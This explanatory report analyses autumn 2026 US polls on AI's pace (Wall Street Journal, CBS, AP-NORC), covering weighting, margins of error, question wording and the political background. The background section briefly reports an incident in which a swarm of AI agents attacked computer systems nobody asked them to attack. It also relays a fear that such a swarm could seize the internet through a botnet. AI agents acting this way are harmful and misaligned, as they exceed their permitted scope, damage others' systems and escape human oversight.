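# The Wall Street Journal poll of October 2026 on how fast AI should move

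## The argument over AI's speed in autumn 2026, and how to read a poll about it

In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal published a poll on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should move. It found that 28 percent of Americans wanted AI to go full speed ahead, while the rest wanted to slow it, pause it or stop it for good. Since July, leaders and employees of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, had been calling for AI development to slow down, or for the means to slow it. President Donald Trump resisted, mainly because he thought China would gain. Congressional elections were due on November 3.

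"Slow down" covered several quite different requests in these months, and any poll answer with those words in it carries the same ambiguity.

### What the calls asked for

Lab employees acted first. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Clark reprinted it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signers argued that the labs may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing on its own. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. They did not yet call for a slowdown, a point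 the blogger thezvi made at the time in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By August 4 more than 1,300 people had signed.

The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wanted the labs to work together until progress on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems.

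The call that drew most attention came on September 12 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI itself was helping to build the next generation. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a swarm of this kind might, in 6 to 12 months' time, be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay sets out three steps:

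- Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

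The step Anthropic took alone is a form of inspection. The second step contains the actual speed limit and depends on other people. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hoped it might add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They endorsed quite different things, as *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) showed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national safety requirements and international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei, and had suggested over the summer that competitors spend a week or two testing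 each other's new models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and had a separate plan for an industry-funded standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown and thought each company should set its own pace. None of these executives wanted AI development to stop immediately.

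### Trump's reply and the White House accord

Trump answered the next day, during a trip to Ireland. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he accepted some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He mainly argued that the United States led China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, shared the worry about China but wanted guardrails and "one big meeting" with the industry. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the labs that if they did not want superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything), they could simply agree not to build it. That is a fair challenge to a company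 that says it wants to slow down, but it doesn't address the staff statement's reason for involving governments, which was that a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others.

At the meeting on September 29, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It was called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the steps were voluntary and that some companies were already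 taking a few of them. These are checks on how companies work, and a company could carry out all of them while developing AI as fast as it could. The labs were evidently not satisfied. By December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on a single day.

Much of the argument about AI in the election campaign concerned data centers, the warehouses of computers on which it runs. Superville and Tang described alarm in both parties over farmland, water and electricity bills. A voter who told a pollster that AI should slow down may have been thinking of a swarm of agents or of a data center being built nearby.

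### Who answers a poll

A poll questions a small group of people to estimate what a larger population thinks, and polls on AI do not all choose the same population. Some cover all American adults, while others cover only registered voters. Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. A gap between a poll of all adults and a poll of registered voters need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

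Most online polls draw their respondents from a panel, a standing group of people who answer surveys regularly. Pollsters recruit a probability panel by random selection, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, often for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheaper and quicker, and good pollsters get decent results from them, but only by assuming that volunteers resemble everyone else after corrections for age, education and other traits. That assumption is a little doubtful in polls about AI, because people who sign up for internet surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than people of the same age and schooling who don't.

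Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. Suppose people under 30 make up 20 percent of adults but only 10 percent of a sample. The pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else as about 0.89 of a person. If 20 percent of the young and 30 percent of the others want full speed, the raw sample gives 29 percent and the weighted one gives 28. Weighting can only repair imbalances in traits that the pollster has measured. It also makes the result depend more on a small number of young respondents, so a few unusual ones can distort it more.

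Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the design of the sample multiply the variance of a result (its scatter from one possible sample to the next). A common approximation divides the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. For the made-up sample above, it gives 1.11. Real surveys weight on several traits at once, and their design effects are usually higher. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from early 2026, used a probability panel and weighted by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region, among other things. Its design effect was 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews carried about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample.

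### The margin of error

The result for the whole sample is the topline. Because a different random draw would have reached different people, the topline comes with a margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √(design effect)

Here p is the result as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The multiplier 1.96 gives 95 percent confidence, which means that if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure for the population. For a result of 28 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.28 × 0.72, or 0.2016. Dividing by 1,000 respondents and taking the square root gives 0.0142, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or a margin of 2.8 percentage points. The design effect then widens this margin.

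| Respondents | Design effect | Margin of error for a result of 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 (none) | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.68 | ±3.6 points |
| 300 | 1 (none) | ±5.1 points |
| 300 | 1.68 | ±6.6 points |

With Annenberg's design effect, a 28 percent result from 1,000 people is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 24 to 32 percent. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many interviews.

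Pollsters normally publish one margin for the whole survey, calculated for a result of 50 percent, where the margin is widest. Annenberg's published figure is 3.5 points, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.5. If a pollster publishes the margin but not the design effect, a reader can use the margin to estimate it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC poll with 2,140 respondents and a margin of 2.9 points. Without weighting, the margin would have been 2.1 points, so the design effect must have been roughly 1.9.

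The rows for 300 people matter because newspapers often report results for single groups, such as Republicans or people under 30, and each of those results is based only on that group's members. In Annenberg's survey, 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 115 respondents were independents. If the survey's overall design effect holds within that group, their 72 percent has a margin of error of nearly 11 points, and the gap between them and Democrats could easily be chance. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is unlikely to be chance, because each of those groups had more than 500 members and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points.

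All of this measures only the chance variation in who is sampled. An opt-in panel isn't drawn at random, so a margin calculated this way also depends on the assumption that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. No margin, on any kind of panel, covers the error from a badly chosen question.

### Two kinds of question about speed

Polls about the speed of AI measure either pace judgements or pace preferences. A pace judgement is an opinion about whether AI is currently moving too fast, too slowly or about right. The AP-NORC poll asked for this judgement, and 64 percent chose "too fast". A pace preference is an opinion about what should happen next, such as full speed, slowing or stopping. The Journal's 28 percent figure measures a pace preference.

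For many people these are probably the same opinion, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone who takes Trump's view of China can think AI is moving uncomfortably fast and still want full speed, because the alternative looks worse. Someone else can find today's pace about right and still favor a pause, meaning a temporary stop to developing more powerful AI, because they worry about the systems that come next. Amodei's case rests largely on what AI might be able to do in 6 to 12 months.

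The choice of answers also affects the result. Suppose one poll offers "speed up", "keep the present pace" and "slow down", while another offers "full speed ahead", "slow down", "pause" and "stop for good". People content with the present pace can say so in the first poll. In the second they have to pick between full speed and slowing, and whichever they choose, that side gains supporters who never felt strongly. The second list also has three restrictive answers and only one permissive answer, which is at one end of the list, and people without a firm view tend to avoid the ends. Neither list has an answer for someone who agrees with the July staff statement, which called for the ability to slow AI later and took no position on slowing it now.

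"Not sure" answers matter in the same way. In Annenberg's survey, 1 percent of respondents chose "not sure" when asked whether there was too little or too much regulation, and 33 percent chose it when asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Perhaps the second question was harder, or the "not sure" option was easier to see on that screen. The federal government's share on that question was 52 percent of everyone asked and 78 percent of those who picked a side.

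## The Wall Street Journal poll: the question, the answers and the groups

The only available account of the Journal's result is one sentence long: 28 percent wanted full speed ahead, and the rest wanted AI slowed or stopped, temporarily or permanently. Searches for the Journal's article, for its toplines and for other outlets' accounts of the poll found none of them. The Journal may well have published all the details, but for now even the 28 percent is unconfirmed. The missing details are:

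- the dates of publication and of the interviews
- the pollster, the sample size, the method and the margin of error
- whether the sample was all adults or registered voters
- the exact question and answers, with the share for each answer, including any "not sure"
- the breakdowns by party, age, sex, education and use of AI
- the poll's other questions about AI, and any earlier Journal result on the same question

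The list of answers could greatly change how a reader should interpret the 28 percent, while the sample size would hardly change it.

### Whether "the rest" means 72 percent

The 28 percent who wanted full speed leave 72 percent who wanted AI slowed or stopped only if every respondent picked a side. Everyone did in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), where 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and 23 percent quickly. But when Blue Rose Research (2026) asked in March about the current pace of AI, 15 percent answered "not sure". If as many of the Journal's respondents had no opinion, the share for slowing or stopping would be 57 percent. That's still twice the share for full speed, but much less lopsided than 72 to 28.

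Offering a middle answer can reduce the shares for the other answers even more. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) gave respondents an argument for each side and found 47 percent leaning towards slowing down, 24 percent leaning towards speeding up and 29 percent on neither side. Those shares are nearly three years old and AI has changed enormously since, so they are no guide to opinion now, but they do show how many people may choose a neutral answer when it is offered. If Verasight had made the neutral group choose, and that group had split like everyone else, the share for speeding up would have been 34 percent instead of 24 without anyone changing their opinion.

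It is also unclear how many restrictive answers the Journal offered. "Slowed or stopped, temporarily or permanently" could describe three answers (slow down, pause and stop for good), or four if people could choose between a temporary slowdown and a lasting one. Or the pollster may have asked two questions and put the one about duration only to people who had rejected full speed.

This matters because the 72 percent could combine very different views. If 60 percent wanted AI slowed, 8 percent wanted a pause and 4 percent wanted it stopped for good, most Americans would be fairly close to Amodei, who wanted a slower pace without a halt to training. If the shares were 20, 27 and 25 percent, a majority would want development to halt, at least for a while, which none of the lab leaders had proposed. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, was that Americans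 wanted to slow development but not stop it. That makes a split like the first more likely, though a different list of answers could produce a different result.

### What "full speed ahead" may have meant

Only 8 percent of Americans in the October AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported thought AI was moving too slowly, as did 2 percent in Blue Rose Research's survey. If the Journal polled a roughly similar public, at least 20 of its 28 percentage points came from people who thought the pace was about right or too fast. So the 28 percent probably consists mostly of people who would leave AI alone or who dislike the alternatives more.

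That inference depends on the question's wording, and "full speed ahead" may be a journalist's paraphrase of something milder, such as letting development continue. If respondents did see that phrase, it may have put off some lukewarm supporters. In Verasight's survey, 24 percent of respondents were on the faster side, but only 10 percent of all respondents fully favored speeding up.

The question may also have included a reason for each answer. The 23 percent in Axios' poll accepted mistakes along the way in return for quicker breakthroughs. Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that 2 in 10 registered voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, while 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage risks. If the Journal's question mentioned China, medical breakthroughs or lost jobs, the 28 percent partly reflects what people thought of that argument. If it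 gave no reasons, people supplied their own, and the result doesn't show what they were.

### Who answered, and when

Polls vary widely in sample size. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a survey of 1,005 registered voters, picked at random from a national voter file and reached by landline, cellphone or text message. Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,594 people from online panels. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin of error on a 28 percent result would be about 3.6 points for the smaller sample and 1.4 for the larger. Either way, somewhat more than a quarter of the public wanted full speed.

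The margin of error for a result depends on how many people answered that question. Verasight described a survey of 3,000 adults but listed 1,000 respondents and a margin of 3.5 points beside this result, so probably only a third of the sample got the question. The Journal's pollster may also have split its sample, perhaps to test two wordings.

Whether the sample was all adults or registered voters probably makes little difference to the result, unless registered and unregistered adults disagree sharply. Suppose three quarters of adults are registered and 28 percent of those want full speed. If 20 percent of unregistered adults agreed, the figure for all adults would be 26 percent. If 40 percent agreed, it would be 31 percent. An opt-in panel is a bigger worry, because if its volunteers were unusually keen on technology, the true figure would be below 28 percent.

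A poll published in October may reflect opinions from earlier months. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) came out on October 8 with toplines labeled September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished interviewing for its summer survey on July 19 and dated the results August 10. If the Journal's interviews took place before September 12, respondents had not yet heard Amodei and the other lab leaders endorse a slower pace. If they took place after September 29, some respondents may have thought that the White House accord had dealt with the problem.

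Without an earlier Journal result on the same question, the 28 percent doesn't show whether support for full speed was rising or falling during these months. Annenberg repeated many of its winter questions in the summer to see whether opinion had changed, and compared the results.

### Differences between groups

Without breakdowns by group, it is impossible to say whether Republicans, men or frequent users of AI were more likely to favor full speed in the Journal's poll. The party breakdown would be the most useful. Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown in September, so if the 28 percent who favored full speed were mostly Republicans, some of that support might reflect loyalty to him and could fade if he changed course. An even spread across the parties would point to something else, such as experience with AI at work.

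Even a published breakdown would need a large sample to show differences between groups reliably. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 48 percent of men and 40 percent of women were optimistic about AI's future. With about 3,300 people of each sex and the same design effect of 1.68, the margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin would be about 8 points, and the same gap could just about be due to chance. For the share choosing full speed, two groups of 300 people would have to differ by more than about 9 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

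## CBS News, September 2026: slow AI down or stop it?

CBS News published a poll about AI on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Anthony Salvanto, Jennifer De Pinto and Fred Backus reported for CBS News that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is probably the closest comparison for the Journal's result, because both polls came out in the same autumn and measured how fast people wanted AI to move. However, CBS News reported slowing and stopping as separate preferences, while the one-line account of the Journal's poll combines them.

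CBS News also ran a video about the poll under a title beginning "Most Americans", so presumably more than half of respondents favored slowing AI down. Searches for the toplines did not find the share for each answer, the exact wording, the sample, the interview dates, the margin of error or the breakdowns by party and age.

Sampling error was probably small. The polling firm YouGov, which conducted the network's AI surveys in the spring, interviewed 2,500 adults in March, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (CBS News, 2026), and 2,064 in May, with a margin of 2.7 points (CBS News, 2026). If the September sample was about as large, a share above roughly 53 percent in favor of slowing AI down would be a fairly safe majority. However, YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and according to the network's notes on method, the margin doesn't account for bias in who joins.

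### What happens when "slow" and "stop" are added together

Suppose a poll finds that 10 percent of people want to speed AI up, 20 percent want to keep the present pace, 52 percent want to slow it down and 18 percent want to stop it. These shares are invented, but they would fit the CBS headline. A newspaper could truthfully print any of the following:

| Headline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
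| Most Americans want to slow AI down | slow | 52% |
| Seven in ten want AI slowed or stopped | slow, stop | 70% |
| Four in five don't want AI stopped | speed up, keep the pace, slow | 82% |

A reader of the second headline would probably think the public was close to wanting AI shut down, and a reader of the third would think it was fairly relaxed. Both headlines get most of their numbers from the same people, the 52 percent who chose slowing. The two combined shares come to 152 percent because each of them includes that group:

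share for slowing or stopping + share against stopping = 100% + share for slowing

So the more popular slowing is, the more overwhelming both combined headlines look, even though they pull in opposite directions.

The same arithmetic applies to the Journal's poll. If everyone picked a side, 72 percent opposed full speed. The share opposed to any halt, temporary or permanent, would be the 28 percent for full speed plus those who chose slowing. If more than 44 percent chose slowing, more people opposed a halt than opposed full speed. If a majority chose slowing, as seems to have happened in the CBS poll, at least 78 percent opposed a halt, and an editor could have led with that figure instead.

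That last step borrows a result from a different question, so it is only a rough guide. The Journal's respondents could apparently choose a temporary stop. If CBS News didn't offer that answer, people who wanted a temporary stop had to pick between slowing and stopping for good, and many of them probably picked slowing. The Journal's share for slowing would then be lower than the CBS share even if both samples held the same opinions.

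### When the sum is fair

Adding the two answers can be reasonable, depending on which decision the total is meant to inform. Amodei and the other lab leaders were asking for a slower pace, and Trump was resisting one. If Congress had to choose between a slowdown and carrying on as before, most people who want AI stopped would presumably take the slowdown, so it makes sense to count them as supporting it. If Congress were voting on a halt, though, the people who chose slowing should be counted against it.

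Slowing can win both of those votes without being the most popular answer. Say 30 percent want AI stopped, 25 percent want it slowed and 45 percent want it to go on at least as fast as now. A slowdown then beats a halt by 70 to 30 and the present pace by 55 to 45, although it was the first choice of the smallest group. In the Journal's poll, slowing would win both votes as long as more than 22 percent chose it.

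This assumes that people rank the options in order of speed, so that someone who wants a halt prefers a slowdown to the present pace. Some people will rank them differently. A person might want every country to stop but, failing that, prefer the United States to develop AI as fast as possible rather than slow down alone and let China catch up. Another might want a halt because they distrust the companies, and so see little value in a slowdown run by those same companies. There are probably too few such people to overturn a large majority, but their number can't be determined from a poll that allows one answer per person.

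The CBS headline also doesn't show whether CBS asked one question or two. If it asked one, respondents would have chosen between slowing, stopping and any other options listed. If it asked two, they could have answered separately on each, and people who can say yes to both often do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found nearly three quarters of adults in favor of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds in favor of an immediate pause. Those shares add up to well over 100 percent, so at least a third of adults must have supported both.

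### Two sums from earlier CBS polls

CBS News has itself combined answers in this way. When it asked in May whether government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately, 47 percent said "probably will not" and 20 percent said "certainly will not." CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported the total as two-thirds of Americans. Adding those two answers is safer than adding "slow down" and "stop," because both groups expect the same thing and differ only in how sure they are.

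Even so, groups with similar totals can hold different views. Among people under 30, 61 percent doubted the government, compared with 64 percent of those 65 and over, a gap that could easily be chance. But 23 percent of the younger group were certain, compared with 12 percent of the older one, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The same could be true of the Journal's 72 percent. Young and old, or Republicans and Democrats, might reject full speed in similar numbers while one group mostly wanted a slower pace and the other mostly wanted a halt.

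In a December 2025 poll, CBS News (2025) asked about the Trump administration's focus on promoting AI development, and 45 percent said it was too much, 43 percent said it was about right and 12 percent said it was not enough. The "about right" answers can be counted with either side, so 88 percent did not want more promotion and 55 percent did not object to the current amount. The Journal's 28 percent falls between the 12 percent who wanted more and the 55 percent who did not object, as we would expect if it includes many people who would leave AI alone. The fit may be a coincidence, because the two questions were asked ten months apart and are about different things.

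### Harm by AI and harm by people

In the September poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News found optimism in some areas, but more pessimism overall. In the same fortnight, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were nonetheless much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

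Someone who mainly fears criminals with AI tools would get limited comfort from a halt, since existing models would remain in use. They may care more about rules and policing, and 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Someone who mainly fears AI acting on its own has a better reason to want development stopped, because that danger grows with each more capable system. If fear of misuse is more common, that would help explain why so many people are frightened of AI but don't want it stopped.

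YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for the Economist from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. With the party mix of the May CBS sample, that works out at about 42 percent of the public. A large majority had some concern about AI in late September, but if only about two in five thought the risks very serious, the public could plausibly want AI to slow down without wanting it to end.

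The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is the best available hint about how the parties split on pace in the CBS poll. It suggests that Democrats were keener to slow or stop AI, but it doesn't show whether they were keener to stop it outright. That question is more interesting because Republican voters who only wanted a slower pace would still have disagreed with Trump.

### Jobs and scientific advances

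Americans in the September poll were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it might take jobs. The May poll supplies a baseline for the jobs question. CBS News asked then whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs available in the United States:

| Group | Fewer jobs | No effect | More jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 17% | 18% |
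| Democrats | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Independents | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Republicans | 56% | 19% | 25% |
| Under 30 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| 30 to 44 | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| 45 to 64 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 66% | 14% | 20% |

A majority of every group in the table, including Republicans, expected fewer jobs. The 18-point gap between the parties is well outside the margin of error on the difference, about 7 points. Pessimism was highest among people aged 45 to 64, many of whom have years of work left and may find it hard to retrain. CBS News suggested that young people were less pessimistic because they tend to be more familiar with AI. That may be right, but the table can't separate familiarity from other differences between young and older people, such as how much of a career they have to lose.

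Only the May shares on jobs are available, so we can't tell whether opinion moved between May and September. The weights in the May poll imply a design effect of about 1.64, close to Annenberg's. If the September poll had the same size and design, the share expecting fewer jobs would have to rise to about 69 percent or fall to about 61 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The wording of the questions would also have to match. A retired person may expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without being concerned about it, while someone who would lose out may worry a great deal about job losses they think unlikely. If the September question asked about concern, the change of question would explain part of the difference from May's 65 percent.

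On science, CBS News's May poll instead asked what AI companies were trying to do. It found that 71 percent of adults thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advancements, and 78 percent thought they were trying to replace human workers. Those shares add up to 149 percent, so at least 49 percent of adults must have believed both. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the companies had scientific aims (79 percent to 70) and less likely to think they wanted to replace workers (71 percent to 83).

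Older people were also more likely to believe that the companies were working on science and medicine. Among those 65 and over, 79 percent believed this, compared with 65 percent of those under 30. This may be partly because older people have more use for new medicine. Young people are more familiar with AI and were less pessimistic than their elders about jobs, but they weren't more favorable towards AI on every question.

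About half the public or more thought the companies were after both medical progress and the replacement of workers, which may explain why many people preferred slowing AI down. Stopping it would mean giving up the treatments, and full speed would leave workers less time to find other work. Neither poll asked directly about motives, so this is a guess, but it fits the hope about science, fear for jobs and preference for slowing over stopping that CBS News reported in September.

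## AP-NORC, October 2026: is AI developing too fast?

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked adults about AI's current pace, whereas CBS News asked what people wanted to happen next. In the AP-NORC results, released on October 8, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

The interviews ran from September 24 to 28, after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply but just before the White House accord.

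AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from AmeriSpeak, the probability panel of NORC at the University of Chicago. Some answered by telephone, which helps in a poll about AI because a purely online survey would miss people who rarely use the internet. The sample included 1,066 Democrats, counting people who lean towards the party, but only 669 Republicans, according to the sample sizes that AP-NORC (2026) published with the same survey's questions about Trump. Weighting should have corrected most of any imbalance. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the 2024 presidential vote among the traits the center weights on, and it probably did the same in September. Any remaining imbalance would matter little, since shifting 8 percent of the sample from Democrats to Republicans would lower the share for "too fast" by less than 2 points.

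Neither the center's release nor the AP's news story prints the full question. The release refers to AI technology "in the U.S.", while the story refers only to AI. If the question mentioned the United States, people who worry mainly about Chinese AI may have left that worry out of their answer. On the Trump questions, AP-NORC reversed the order of the answers for half the sample so that neither always came first. If it did the same for the pace question, the 64 percent figure for "too fast" was not inflated by that answer always coming first.

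### Party and age

Among Democrats, 76 percent thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 6 points, so the parties clearly differed. The Republicans who thought so may not have been a majority of their party, because the margin of error on their 54 percent is 4.7 points. Still, about half of Trump's party thought AI was developing too fast, and he had just refused to slow it down.

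The gap was smaller in three polls from earlier in the year, in which YouGov (2026) put similar questions to American adults. The table gives the share in each party who thought AI was moving too fast:

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
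| YouGov, July 25–27 | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | not in the release | 54% | 22 points |

The Republican figure had already fallen to 56 percent in July, well before Trump rejected a slowdown, and was only 2 points lower in September, so there is little sign that Republicans followed him. The gap between the parties grew from 12 points to 22, mostly because of a change among Democrats, and chance could account for a good part of that growth. If YouGov surveyed about 500 people from each party and the design effect was 2, the margin of error on the 10-point increase would be about 11 points.

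The results conflict on whether younger or older people are more worried. Ortutay and Sanders reported that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, but gave no percentages. In early May, YouGov had found that 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. Three weeks later, 28 percent of people under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18 percent of older people.

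Young people may have become more worried over the summer. The difference may also come from YouGov's opt-in panel. CBS News used the same panel for its May question about jobs, so much of the evidence that young people are more relaxed about AI comes from one group of volunteers. But in the early May poll of that panel, 60 percent of those under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 51 percent of all adults.

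### What people wanted from the government

AP-NORC also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. These are the shares who called each goal extremely or very important, as Ortutay and Sanders described them:

| Goal | Share calling it extremely or very important | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | about 8 in 10 | similar |
| Protecting American workers | about 8 in 10 | similar |
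| Minimizing environmental harm | most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the economy | most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | about half | similar |
| Competing with China | slightly under half | Republicans higher |

Competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, came last among the goals people rated. But they could rate as many goals highly as they liked, so the ratings don't show which goal a person would give up if two conflicted. At least 3 in 10 must have rated both human control and innovation highly, because the two shares add up to about 130 percent. Someone who called competing with China only "somewhat" important might still object to a slowdown that let China take the lead.

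More surprisingly, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to promote innovation, even though Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. Many Democrats probably saw no conflict between objecting to AI's speed and supporting progress. They may have wanted better AI, or AI that does different things, developed slowly enough for workers and regulators to adjust.

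### Trump's handling of AI, and trust in the parties

31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 67 percent disapproved. This is weaker evidence about views of his AI policy than it looks, because many people who hadn't followed that policy may have given their general opinion of him. In the same survey, 31 percent approved of his overall performance as president and 69 percent disapproved. His approval on some other issues differed more from his overall rating, at 26 percent on the economy and 39 percent on immigration.

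A poll from the middle of September supports this explanation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, let people answer "not sure":

| Trump's handling of | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| his job as president | 37% | 61% | 2% |
| AI policy | 19% | 52% | 29% |

Nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump, but three in ten had no opinion of his AI policy. Among Republicans, 42 percent were unsure and 40 percent approved. Likely voters probably follow politics more closely than the average adult, so an even larger share of AP-NORC's respondents might have chosen "not sure" if they could. In AP-NORC's Trump questions, about 1 percent or fewer answered "don't know," which suggests that the center didn't offer that option prominently, if at all.

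Neither party had an advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, 39 percent trusted neither and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI, and roughly 3 in 10 chose neither. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, was frustrated that Trump opposed regulation but doubted that Democrats would do better. People like Stewart may want AI to develop more slowly but hesitate to support a particular plan for slowing it if the plan gives more power to politicians they don't trust.

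### What a "not sure" answer does to the figures

Several other pollsters asked people in 2026 to judge the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January. In the table, the "no pace chosen" column shows Pew's "not sure" share. For the other polls, it shows what remains after subtracting the three published shares from 100%. The last column shows the "too fast" share among people who chose a pace.

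| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No pace chosen | Too fast, among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News in RealClearPolling, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
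| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The two polls from May and early June show the problem most clearly. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens for the first, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the second, three weeks later, had a sample of 1,604. The share for "too fast" fell from 71 to 65 percent, slightly more than chance would usually produce. But the three answers add up to 100 percent in the first poll and 88 percent in the second, most likely because only the second offered "not sure" or counted the people who chose it. Among people who chose a pace, the share for "too fast" rose by 3 points.

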